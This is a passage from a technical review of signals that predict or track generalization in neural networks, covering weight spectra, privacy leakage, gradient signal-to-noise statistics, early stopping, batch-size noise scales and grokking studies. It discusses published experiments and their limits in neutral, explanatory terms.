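Mason-Williams and colleagues also controlled alpha during training. Any matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain only directions and Σ contains the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. They fixed Σ so that every layer had an alpha in a chosen range and trained only U and V. On MNIST, networks with alphas of 18 to 20 reached 90.2% accuracy, about the same as networks with alphas of 2 to 6 or 10 to 12. All of them did worse than ordinary networks, so fixing the spectrum reduced accuracy, but the choice of spectrum made little difference.

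A second experiment started with all singular values equal to 1 and varied which parts could train. The first row corresponds to ordinary training.

| Parts that could train | Test accuracy | Average alpha at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Directions and singular values | 97.5% | 34 |
| Directions only | 95.5% | about 100,000 |
| Singular values only | 37.2% | 10 |

The worst networks had the alpha closest to the healthy range, and the best had an alpha of 34, so good performance on MNIST does not require a healthy alpha. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that most of the learning consists of changes to the directions. The spectrum also matters, since letting it change as well cut the error from 4.5% to 2.5%. It might matter more on tasks harder than MNIST.

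Even if good performance doesn't require an alpha in the healthy range, trained networks often end up there, and initialization appears to be part of the reason. Across 410 networks initialized with different spectra, the final average alpha rose with the initial one. Networks with the usual random initialization ended inside the range. Most of those that started between 1 and 3 failed to learn the task. Those that started well above 6 did learn it, and their alpha drifted down towards the range without always reaching it. This drift fits Martin and Mahoney's idea that SGD makes spectra heavier-tailed, which Mason-Williams and colleagues accept as another part of the explanation.

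### Doubts about the power law

Alpha has its intended meaning only if the tail follows a power law. Other distributions look similar over a short range, including the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the eigenvalues follow a bell curve. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, while a lognormal tail bends downwards. If the tail is lognormal, its slope depends on where it is measured, so the fitted alpha depends on the chosen cutoff as well as the layer.

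Mason-Williams and colleagues used likelihood-ratio tests to compare the fits. For their MNIST networks, they pooled each layer's eigenvalues over all 100 networks, which gave 51,200 eigenvalues for each of the first five layers. The lognormal and two other alternatives fitted significantly better than the power law in every layer. Pooling may have contributed to this result, because a mixture of 100 power laws with different exponents and cutoffs is not itself a power law.

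They tested the layers of five large pretrained networks individually. The lognormal fitted significantly better than the power law in 20 of the 345 layers, the power law fitted significantly better in none, and the test was inconclusive in the other 325. So the power law is not clearly wrong for large networks, but a single layer rarely has enough eigenvalues in its tail to confirm it. Another alternative, a power law with an exponential cutoff, did better than the plain power law in more than 20 layers, though still a minority. Martin and Hinrichs already accept this cutoff as an effect of finite matrix size.

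The problem is worse in small layers. The output layer of a ten-class classifier has only ten eigenvalues. Across the 100 MNIST networks, its alpha averaged 3.8 with a standard deviation of about 8, even though the networks were almost equally accurate.

### Spectra and privacy leakage

A network that memorizes its training data may also reveal whose data it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out from a network's behaviour whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training set. The strongest attacks train dozens of comparison networks with and without the record, so using them to check a network before release takes a lot of computation. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, investigated whether the spectra of weight matrices could warn of this leakage with less computation.

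They trained 44 fully connected networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on a tabular dataset of 58,310 records. They attacked each network using 64 comparison networks. They measured the attacker's overall ability to tell members from non-members, and the share of members it could identify while mislabeling only one non-member in a thousand. The second measure is closer to a realistic threat. The table gives Spearman correlations, with CIFAR-10 first and the tabular data second.

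| Measure | Overall attack success | Success with few false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | −0.08, 0.61 | −0.36, −0.37 |
| Log alpha-norm | −0.50, 0.10 | −0.55, −0.41 |
| Stable rank | 0.87, 0.60 | 0.02, −0.44 |
| Generalization gap | 0.68, 0.54 | 0.04, −0.34 |

Stable rank is the sum of a layer's eigenvalues divided by the largest one, so it is an effective count of the directions the layer uses. For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, it is 15/8, or about 1.9. The log alpha-norm is the logarithm of the sum of the eigenvalues after each is raised to the power alpha.

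Stable rank predicted overall attack success better than the generalization gap did on both datasets. Together, the gap and the logarithm of stable rank explained 82% of the variation on CIFAR-10 and 62% on the tabular data, while the gap alone explained 43% and 38%. Preen and Smith did not test the combined predictions on networks left out of the fit.

Stable rank also correlated with test accuracy (0.73 and 0.57), so a high value can't simply mean that a network generalizes badly. Preen and Smith think stable rank mainly reflects capacity, because larger matrices naturally have a higher stable rank and larger networks have more room to memorize. Their comparison doesn't include width or the number of weights. If either predicts leakage equally well, an auditor wouldn't need to calculate a spectrum.

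Capacity is less likely to explain the results for attacks with few false accusations, where stable rank was inconsistent. In those results, a lower alpha went with more leakage on both datasets, though the correlations were modest. According to the theory, a layer's spectrum develops a heavier tail, and so a lower alpha, as the layer absorbs more structure from its training data, and some of that structure may be specific to individual records. Preen and Smith raise this possibility, but they tested only one simple type of network and one kind of attack.

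## Gradient statistics and the onset of overfitting

Gradients can give some idea of whether a network is currently learning something the training examples share, because each example has its own gradient. The spectrum of a weight matrix can't show this, because the matrix combines the effects of all the examples. Early in training, the gradients for different examples tend to point in similar directions, since the same change to a weight improves the predictions for many of them. Once the network has learned the shared patterns, it starts fitting peculiarities of individual examples, such as wrong labels, and the gradients diverge. Several researchers have proposed this divergence as a sign that overfitting has begun. If it worked, nobody would need to hold out some examples as a validation set, which is the usual way to decide when to stop training.

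### The signal-to-noise ratio

The gradient signal-to-noise ratio of a weight is the square of its mean gradient divided by the variance of the gradient across examples. Suppose four examples give one weight the gradients 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. The mean is 1 and the variance is 0.02, so the ratio is 50. If the gradients are 3, −2, 4 and −1, the mean is still 1 but the variance is 6.5, so the ratio is about 0.15. Gradient descent changes the weight by the same amount in both cases, but in the second case a small step raises the loss on two of the four examples.

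Rescaling ReLU layers multiplies a weight's gradient by the same factor for every example. This factor cancels in the ratio, which is therefore invariant to the rescaling, unlike weight norms and raw sharpness.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, derived a link between this ratio and the generalization gap. They compared how much one step of gradient descent lowers the training loss and the test loss. Chance features of the training set contribute to the training gradient, and following them lowers the training loss but on average does nothing for the test loss. The expected fall in test loss, divided by the expected fall in training loss, is

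R = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ Wⱼ/(rⱼ + 1/n),

where n is the number of training examples, rⱼ is the signal-to-noise ratio of weight j, and Wⱼ is the share of the fall in training loss that comes from updating that weight. If every weight has the same ratio r, the formula simplifies to nr/(nr + 1). With four examples, a ratio of 50 gives 0.995, while a ratio of 0.15 gives 0.38, so the test loss falls only 38% as much as the training loss. With 1,000 examples, even a ratio of 0.15 gives 0.99.

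The derivation assumes that the learning rate is very small and that training and test gradients have the same distribution. The second assumption holds at initialization but fails as the network fits its training examples. The formula is therefore most reliable before overfitting, when it describes how fast the generalization gap begins to grow.

To test the formula, Liu and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST digits with full-batch gradient descent. They varied the width, the number of training images (1,000 to 15,000) and the share of random labels (up to 50%). The predicted and measured values of R agreed closely at first and less closely later, but they were still highly correlated after 2,500 passes through the data. Some of this correlation may come from the size of the training set, which appears in the formula and would affect R regardless of the gradients.

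When the network was trained on real labels, the average ratio rose early in training and stayed high. With random labels it stayed low, even though both networks reached zero training loss. The underlying agreement between examples' gradients was weak even with real labels. For a typical weight, the share of examples whose gradients had the same sign rose from about 50% to 56%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to feature learning. In a two-layer network trained to multiply two numbers, the second layer's ratio rose when the first layer could learn but not when they froze it. This supports their explanation but doesn't show that raising the ratio improves generalization. *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (2023) also points out that Liu and colleagues gave no clear way to raise it.

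A low ratio late in training is harder to interpret. At a minimum of the training loss the mean gradient is zero, so the ratio is zero too, however well the network generalizes. In shallow models such as logistic regression, the ratio falls throughout training for this reason.

### Stopping when the gradient looks like noise

*Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, 2017) had already used almost the same ratio to decide when to stop training. A training set is a finite sample, so even if the gradient over all possible data were zero, the training gradient would usually differ from zero by chance. With M examples, the variance of this difference is the variance of the gradient across examples divided by M. The paper's evidence-based criterion multiplies each weight's signal-to-noise ratio by M, averages the results over the weights, and stops training when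 the average falls below 1. For the two four-example weights above, the ratio times M is 200 for the first and about 0.6 for the second, so the second gradient could easily be sampling noise.

One test of the evidence-based criterion used a breast cancer dataset with 200 examples available for training. A conventional validation set took up 60 of them, and the validation loss kept falling, so it never triggered early stopping. The evidence-based criterion left all 200 examples for training. It stopped somewhat too early, but the test loss was still lower than at any point in the run with 140 examples. Most of that advantage came from the extra training data, which lowered the test loss throughout the run.

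On MNIST, with a large validation set of 10,000 images, the criterion did as well as or better than validation in three runs with SGD. With full-batch gradient descent it stopped too early, at a test loss of about 0.12 compared with 0.09.

Mahsereci and colleagues also built artificial problems in which the starting weights made overfitting impossible. The criterion stopped training anyway, leaving the model underfitted. It detects when the training gradient has become too small to distinguish from noise, which also happens when a model converges normally. Stopping then is useful only if training would otherwise move past a better solution. They argue that it usually would, because otherwise early stopping would not help.

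The same calculation can be used to stop training individual weights. In another MNIST experiment, Mahsereci and colleagues froze each weight once its own score fell below the threshold. By the end, they had frozen about half the network, and up to 80% of one layer, with a similar test loss. *GradES* (2025) applies a related idea to fine-tuning transformers, freezing each attention or feed-forward matrix when its gradient changes become small enough. It reports 1.57 to 7.22 times faster training and 1.2% higher average accuracy on language tasks, and attributes the accuracy gain to less overfitting. Crediting the gradient criterion for that gain would require showing that it works better than training every matrix for less time.

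### The distance between two batches

Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, compare batches instead of single examples. If a network takes a step on batch A, its loss on batch B will usually be higher than if it had taken the step on B. The sum of this increase and the corresponding one for A is approximately the learning rate times the squared distance between the two batch gradients. They call this distance "gradient disparity".

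Splitting the four gradients from the earlier example into two batches, in order, gives batch means of 1.1 and 0.9 for the first weight and 0.5 and 1.5 for the second, so the disparities are 0.2 and 1.0.

Forouzesh and Thiran average the disparity over pairs drawn from five batches and stop training after the fifth pass through the data in which the average rises. Gradients shrink as the loss falls, which could hide growing disagreement between batches, so they first divide the losses in each batch by their standard deviation. In one network, the correlation between disparity and test loss was 0.91 with this correction and 0.79 when they rescaled the gradients instead.

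They mainly compared stopping by disparity with k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k parts and trains k times, holding out a different part each time. With only 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, stopping by disparity gave a test accuracy of 37.0%, compared with 36.0% for cross-validation. With 1,280 CIFAR-100 images and half the labels random, test accuracy was 3.7% with disparity and 1.6% with cross-validation.

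Disparity lets the network train on all the data, which could explain these gains. Forouzesh and Thiran checked this on the noisy CIFAR-100 images by retraining on the full set and stopping at the point found by cross-validation. Accuracy rose only to 1.7%, so disparity seems to have given a better stopping point. But guessing would give 1%, and we can conclude little about practical networks from ones this inaccurate. On the full MNIST training set with half the labels random, all three methods reached about 97.3%.

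They also compared disparity with other gradient statistics. The table shows the test error in another MNIST experiment with half the labels random. The lowest error at any point in training was 13.8%.

| Stopping rule | Test error |
|---|---|
| Gradient disparity | 16.7% |
| Variance of batch gradients | 16.7% |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 17.9% |
| Evidence-based criterion | 24.6% |
| No early stopping | 25.7% |
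| Fifth fall in the signal-to-noise ratio | 35.7% |

In all four settings tested, early stopping based on the signal-to-noise ratio performed worse than no early stopping. Liu and colleagues had not proposed the ratio as a stopping criterion, and a rule that stops training after five falls in the ratio may react to ordinary fluctuations.

Disparity and variance gave identical results in all four settings, and both beat cross-validation each time. The match is expected because, for two independently drawn batches, the average squared disparity is twice the variance of a batch gradient. Disparity therefore measures only the noise in the gradient, so unlike the ratio, it doesn't change merely because the mean gradient has shrunk. This may explain why it works better than the ratio for early stopping.

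Disparity also rose with the share of random labels, often early in training, when the generalization gap did not yet distinguish clean from noisy data. By the end of training, the evidence-based criterion wrongly rated a network with noisier labels as the better one. But disparity's correlation with test loss varied from 0.19 to 0.98 across eight training runs. For a ResNet-18 trained on part of CIFAR-10, its correlation with test error over all noise levels and training steps was only 0.20.

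In one network trained with the Adam optimizer, disparity rose at the right time to trigger stopping, but began to fall after about 20 passes while the test loss kept rising. Someone who looked at disparity only then would have thought the overfitting was going away. Forouzesh and Thiran also acknowledge that no measure of this kind is informative when the gradients are very small.

Rescaling the layers changes disparity, so a single value means little without a comparison. This is less of a problem within one run. In the four settings Forouzesh and Thiran checked, the overall size of the weights changed by less than 1% over 200 epochs. They did have to adjust for the number of weights when they compared networks of different widths.

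### What the size of a gradient leaves open

People who train large networks usually monitor the gradient norm, which takes less computation to record than the variance across examples. A small norm may mean that training has converged, but it can have other causes.

In the two-weight network from the beginning, changing w₁ from 1 to −1 makes the activation zero for x = 1. The output is then 0, and with a target of 1 the loss is 0.5. Both entries of the gradient are still zero, because small changes to either weight have no effect on the output. Saturation can also make the gradient small when the prediction is wrong. A sigmoid unit, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, has a slope of about 0.00005 at an input of 10. If such a unit produces the output and the loss is squared error, the gradient can be tiny even when the output is almost as wrong as possible.

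Scaling up the weights of a normalized layer also shrinks their gradient without changing the function. The average gradient can be small even when individual gradients are large, because they can cancel, as 3 and −3 do. The norm alone cannot show which of these cases applies or whether the network has overfitted.

### Why gradients grow late in long runs

A growing gradient norm is also hard to interpret. The norm often rises sharply near the end of long language-model training runs. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) attributes much of this rise to an interaction between weight decay, normalization and the learning-rate schedule, though it might be mistaken for instability or the start of overfitting.

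Changing the length of a normalized layer's weight vector doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras, every gradient step therefore makes the weight vector longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. With weights w, gradient g, learning rate η and weight decay λ, one step of SGD gives

‖new w‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

The two effects balance when ‖g‖/‖w‖ is approximately √(2λ/η). For a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, this is about 0.045. When Defazio trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with these settings, the normalized layers' ratios started at different values but soon converged to the predicted one.

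Most long runs gradually lower the learning rate towards zero. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the ratio's balance point tenfold, to about 0.45. The actual ratio rises towards this value but lags behind it, because smaller steps change the weights more slowly.

Defazio trained a language model with 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, and the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training. A run of 10 billion tokens, a common length for testing optimizers, was too short to show the rise.

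Defazio then multiplied the weight decay in normalized layers by the current learning rate divided by its maximum, which keeps the balance point constant. This largely removed the rise and also lowered the loss. This is good evidence for the proposed cause, although the theory fits transformers only approximately because not all of their layers feed directly into a normalization. For ResNet-50, the correction removed the sharp rise at the end of training but not a slower rise throughout, which remains unexplained.

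Weight decay also affects the gradient norm. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) studies a method that trains without a conventional schedule and finds that the gradient norm still more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05, but was more stable with 0.002. Someone comparing the norms of two runs would need to know both the schedule and the weight decay before drawing conclusions about what the networks had learned.

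### The gradient noise scale

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) introduced the gradient noise scale, which uses the same comparison of signal and noise to choose the batch size. Its simple version is the sum of the variances of all the weights' gradients, divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. For a single weight, this is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio, so the two weights in the earlier four-example illustration have noise scales of 0.02 and 6.5.

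Averaging the gradient over a larger batch reduces its noise, but with diminishing returns. In the model from "An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training", the best possible improvement from one step is proportional to 1/(1 + 𝓑/B), where B is the batch size and 𝓑 is the noise scale. If 𝓑 is 1,000, a batch of 100 achieves 9% of the maximum improvement, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50%, and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91%. The last increase uses ten times as much data per step for less than twice the progress. The largest useful batch size, called the critical batch size, should therefore be close to the noise scale.

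McCandlish and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, language models, generative models and game-playing agents. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 for a small image model to over 10 million for agents playing Dota 2, and the simple noise scale usually predicted it to within an order of magnitude.

They state explicitly that their theory says nothing about generalization. Their measurements do, however, affect how one should interpret the signal-to-noise ratio. The noise scale normally grows during training because the mean gradient shrinks. On ImageNet it was between 2,000 and 100,000 for most of training and later reached hundreds of thousands or more. Since the noise scale is an inverse signal-to-noise ratio for the whole network, a large fall in that ratio is part of ordinary training and can't by itself indicate overfitting. (Liu and colleagues' average could stay high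 because it gives every weight's ratio equal importance, while the noise scale adds up the variances and the squared means first.)

The noise scale has predicted the critical batch size less well for recent language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly for the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, which were trained on public data. From each of several checkpoints, they continued training for 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes and looked for the largest one that didn't noticeably raise the loss.

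The critical batch size started near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend. The threshold for a noticeable rise in loss was arbitrary, but a different threshold is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

Merrill and colleagues point out that the simple noise scale assumes plain SGD, while language models usually train with Adam. They also note that it assumes the loss curves equally in every direction. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that assumption. In its experiments, increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through training led to a worse loss than using small batches. Keeping small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of the difference,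 while doing the same in random directions barely helped. Because the simple noise scale is a single number for the whole network, it can't represent such differences between directions.

McCandlish and colleagues originally predicted that the noise scale would depend on the loss a model has reached and hardly at all on its size, and this prediction has held up better. *OpenGNS* (2026), a collection of measurements from vision, language and diffusion models, finds roughly the same noise scale across model sizes at equal training loss. Small models could therefore help researchers choose settings for large ones, although *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the simple noise scale only as a useful intuition.

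### Memorization and data quality in language models

Agreement between gradients is harder to interpret as a sign of shared patterns in language models, because training text often contains the same passage many times. Copies of a passage have identical gradients at any given point in training, so they agree perfectly even if the model is memorizing the passage word for word.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied memorization in the Pythia models by breaking down changes in a sequence's loss over training steps and parameters. They found that sequence-level gradient alignment was characteristic of memorization for both duplicated and rare passages. Conflicting gradients from other training text caused forgetting of duplicated passages, which explains why the model needed more exposures to them.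 Agreement among gradients can therefore accompany either generalization or memorization, depending on which examples' gradients agree.

Their decomposition was better than a baseline using the sequence's loss at predicting which sequences a model would memorize, especially in larger models and early in training. Forecasting a specific outcome is a stronger result than finding a correlation at the end of training. They also removed memorized content from the final model by changing a small set of influential parameters. The lower layers were the most involved, which agrees with an earlier finding, cited in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), that memorized paragraphs produce more gradient activity there.

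Researchers have also used gradients to judge training data. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) compared the gradients that high-quality and low-quality instruction data produce in each layer. High-quality data produced gradients with a lower nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) and a higher effective rank (the update was spread over more directions). The pattern held for every quality metric tested.

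The paper interprets the smaller gradients as a sign that the model adapts more easily to good data. But text that a model already predicts well also produces small gradients, and the model may have little left to learn from it. The quality labels came from existing filtering metrics, so the agreement shows that gradients can recover what those filters select. Testing whether gradients can identify better data than the filters do would require training models on each selection and comparing the results.

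## Internal signals of delayed generalization (grokking)

A network that has begun to overfit can still recover if training continues, contrary to what early stopping assumes. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of simple operations, such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. The network received each number as a symbol, with no information about its size. When half of the table was used for training, accuracy on that half was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect.

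Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization grokking. The delay is longest when there is barely enough training data. In one task, when the training set covered 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40–50%.

Grokking is a useful test for indicators because training accuracy stays near 100% throughout the delay and so can't show whether the network has generalized or only memorized its examples. Architecture, data and hyperparameters are also constant within a run, which removes most of the confounders in large comparisons between networks. The number of training steps remains a confounder, since anything that rises or falls steadily during training will correlate with test accuracy. A good indicator therefore has to change at the right time, and one meant for forecasting has to change before test accuracy does.

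### The weight-norm account

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) attribute the delay to the size of the weights. They held the weight norm at a series of fixed values, minimized the training loss at each, and recorded the training and test losses. The training loss is high for small norms and close to zero for all norms above a threshold, so its graph looks like an L. The test loss is lowest near one intermediate norm and rises on both sides, like a U. A network that starts with a large norm soon reaches a point with almost no training loss but a high test loss. The gradient of the training loss is close to zero there, so most further change comes from weight decay, which slowly shrinks the weights towards the norm at which the test loss is low.

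If weight decay of strength γ acts alone, the weight norm shrinks from w₀ to w₀e^(−γt) after time t, so it reaches the best norm, w_c, after time ln(w₀/w_c)/γ. Starting from twice the best norm, this takes about 69 units of time for γ = 0.01 and 690 for γ = 0.001. For a transformer trained on modular addition, the measured delay before generalization was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude.

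Liu and colleagues also produced and removed grokking by changing the size of the weights. A network trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits grokked when they enlarged its initial weights. When they held the transformer's weight norm at 80% of its usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together. These interventions are good evidence that the weight norm influences when a network generalizes.

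A falling weight norm is an unreliable sign that a network is generalizing, because grokking also occurs without weight decay. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division runs, and Liu and colleagues used none when they trained a network to predict a property of molecules. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) repeated the MNIST experiment without weight decay. The network grokked while its norm grew, as another researcher had already observed. With a little weight decay, the network again generalized, but its norm fell or levelled off. How the norm changes therefore depends on the training recipe.

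### An algorithm recovered from the weights

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a grokking network solves its task. The network is a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113 (so 100 + 20 gives 7). It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay, and generalized after about 10,000 passes through the data.

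The network adds by rotation. On a dial with 113 marks, the number 100 is 100/113 of a turn and 20 is 20/113 of a turn. Together they make one full turn plus 7/113, so the pointer stops at 7. The network does the equivalent with sines and cosines:

1. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, converts a and b into sin(wa), cos(wa), sin(wb) and cos(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
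2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and the answer next to it 0.998, which are hard to tell apart. The network instead adds up waves at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If the waves are equally strong, the correct answer scores 5 and the one next to it scores about −2.

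Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the weights and activations, and a sum of the five waves explained 95% of the variance in the output scores. To test this explanation, they removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. The output layer depends mainly on ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

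### Two progress measures

A progress measure is a number that changes gradually as a mechanism forms inside a network, so it can track the mechanism before the network's behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues built two from their removal experiments. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the output scores except the five frequencies and a constant. It is low if the rotation algorithm alone gives the right answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only those five frequencies. It is low if the network has memorized the pairs and high if it depends on the algorithm.

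| Phase | Passes through the data | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Falls suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For 8,000 passes, training and test loss hardly changed while the network gradually built the algorithm. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorized solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks, describes a similar account by Varma and colleagues. In their account, two circuits (groups of components that together carry out a calculation) compete under weight decay, one that memorizes and a more efficient one that generalizes. From this, they correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized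 stops generalizing when it is trained further on a smaller dataset.

These two measures are better justified than most indicators of generalization. Weight norms and sharpness are based on a general idea of what good solutions look like, whereas restricted loss measures a specific calculation that Nanda and colleagues had already shown the network uses. When restricted loss falls, we know what has improved and why the improvement applies to new pairs. Both measures also pass the invariance test because they depend only on the network's outputs.

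Because these measures depend on one mechanism, they do not transfer to other tasks. A network that classifies photographs would not be expected to use these five frequencies, so there is nothing comparable to keep or remove. Even networks trained on the same task can use different frequencies. Prakash and Martin's transformer, also trained on addition modulo 113, mainly used frequencies 6, 16 and 49.

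The measures were also not a practical way to forecast grokking. Nanda and colleagues identified the frequencies in the finished network and then went back to earlier checkpoints, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as the typical procedure. They had no threshold for predicting when test accuracy would jump. Computing the measures requires the network's outputs for all 12,769 pairs, including the test pairs, and anyone with those outputs can measure test accuracy directly.

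### Measurements that change after grokking

Some internal quantities change long after test accuracy has risen. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, roughly the number of directions it uses, in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. In the networks that grokked fastest on addition, the rank was about 50 when test accuracy first reached 90% and about 7 after much longer training. Across settings, the drop took a median of 18,000 more steps, about as long as grokking itself had taken.

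Measuring rank at the moment of grokking could therefore mislead a researcher about the solution the network ends with. In Truong's example, two settings had ranks of 46 and 48 at that moment but ended at 42 and 12. The network that ended at 42 still reached about 99% test accuracy, so good performance does not require a low rank.

The timing also depends on architecture. A transformer without layer normalization had completed 87% of its fall in rank at grokking, compared with 25% for one with layer normalization, although this experiment used few random seeds. Truong also cites a measure of how well a network's Fourier components are synchronized, which reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. In another study that Truong cites, the weight norm lagged behind grokking.

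### Neural collapse and relative flatness

Neural collapse is a pattern that many classifiers develop late in training. In the last hidden layer, the activations for all examples of a class converge towards the class mean. The class means spread out to equal distances and angles from one another, and the output weights line up with them. The network then in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. Neural collapse often accompanies good generalization, and some researchers have suggested that generalization requires it.

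*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova et al., 2025) uses grokking to separate neural collapse from relative flatness, the measure described earlier that combines curvature with weight size. The paper measures collapse for each pair of classes by adding the two classes' spreads around their means and dividing by twice the squared distance between the means. Low values indicate collapse. If both spreads are 1, the result is 0.01 when the means are 10 apart and 0.25 when they are 2 apart.

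In a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the collapse measure was already falling while the network was still memorizing. The relative flatness measure, which is lower when the loss surface is flatter, stayed high until test accuracy began to rise and then dropped sharply. Because collapse can begin without generalization, it is a poor sign of generalization. Relative flatness matched the timing of generalization better, but it changed together with test accuracy, so it did not predict the rise in advance. Power and colleagues had found a similar association among networks that differed only in their random seed. After the same number of training steps, when about half the networks had generalized, sharpness and test accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.80.

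Han and colleagues then intervened on each property. First they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded loose, overlapping clusters. This prevented collapse without changing test accuracy or relative flatness, which is strong evidence that generalization doesn't require collapse.

Next, the researchers added a training term that rewarded sharpness. With this term, a smaller ResNet reached only about 60% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 78% normally. When they removed the term after 200 passes, accuracy recovered and the flatness measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9. A vision transformer trained with the term on 100 ImageNet classes reached 38% accuracy instead of 43%. After they removed the term, its flatness measure fell from about 22,200 to 313.

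This supports a causal role for flatness, but the word "necessary" in the title is too strong. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so a network that reached 60% had generalized considerably while very sharp. The sharpness term may also have done harm other than by increasing sharpness, since Han and colleagues note that it conflicts with the ordinary loss and works only while predictions are uncertain. They also used standard regularization to help the networks recover after removing the term. They report that rewarding flatness does not improve generalization much.

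Han and colleagues prove that neural collapse leads to relative flatness, but in their formula the relative flatness measure approaches zero because the output weights keep growing and prediction confidence rises. A fall in the measure could therefore partly reflect higher confidence rather than a better solution.

### Training phases from weight statistics

Another approach is to record many simple statistics during training and use an algorithm to divide the run into phases. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a hidden Markov model. The model assumes that training moves between a few unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain measurements. Fitting it to the measurements alone gives estimates of what each state looks like and how likely each transition between states is.

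Hu and colleagues trained 40 transformers on addition modulo 113 that differed only in their random seeds. At each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics, including weight norms and the averages and variances of the weights and singular values, then fitted one hidden Markov model to all the runs. Every run began in the same state and reached low test loss in another, but the paths between them differed. The weight norm dropped by 1.68 standard deviations on the fastest path, and by either 0.59 or 2.08 in the first step of the slower paths. The larger drop on a slower path is a problem for any rule that treats a faster fall in the norm as better.

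The states correspond roughly to recognizable phases. In a worked example on a single run, *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (ICLR Blogposts) shows that a model given only weight statistics separates memorization, generalization and convergence. But someone has to look at the loss curves to know which state is which. A boundary between states need not mark an important change in behaviour, since the method also divided the training of ResNets on CIFAR-100 into a series of states, even though they learned smoothly.

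Hu and colleagues also used the share of checkpoints that a run spent in each state to predict when it would reach 90% test accuracy. For modular addition, the shares explained 97.7% of the variance in that time. This is less impressive than it looks, because the shares come from the whole run, and a run that generalizes late will almost inevitably spend more of its checkpoints in the states that come before generalization. Hu and colleagues say that this is not a forecast. For ordinary CIFAR-100 training, where all runs took the same path, the shares explained only 9.4% of the variance.

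The paths also depended on the architecture and training settings. With layer normalization and smaller batches, the transformers learned modular addition about 30 times faster, and all runs followed a single path. Removing batch normalization and the shortcut connections between layers from a ResNet instead produced two paths, one slow and one fast. Phases learned from one setup may therefore not apply to another.

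### Late collapse and correlation traps

Grokking runs usually end soon after test accuracy peaks, but Prakash and Martin continued theirs for up to ten million steps. Their main network had three layers of weights and trained on 1,000 MNIST digits without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and then fell to around 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking. Unlike ungrokking, it happens without any change to the training data. Accuracy of 50% is still above chance, which is 10% for ten digits, though they describe the drop as a return to chance.

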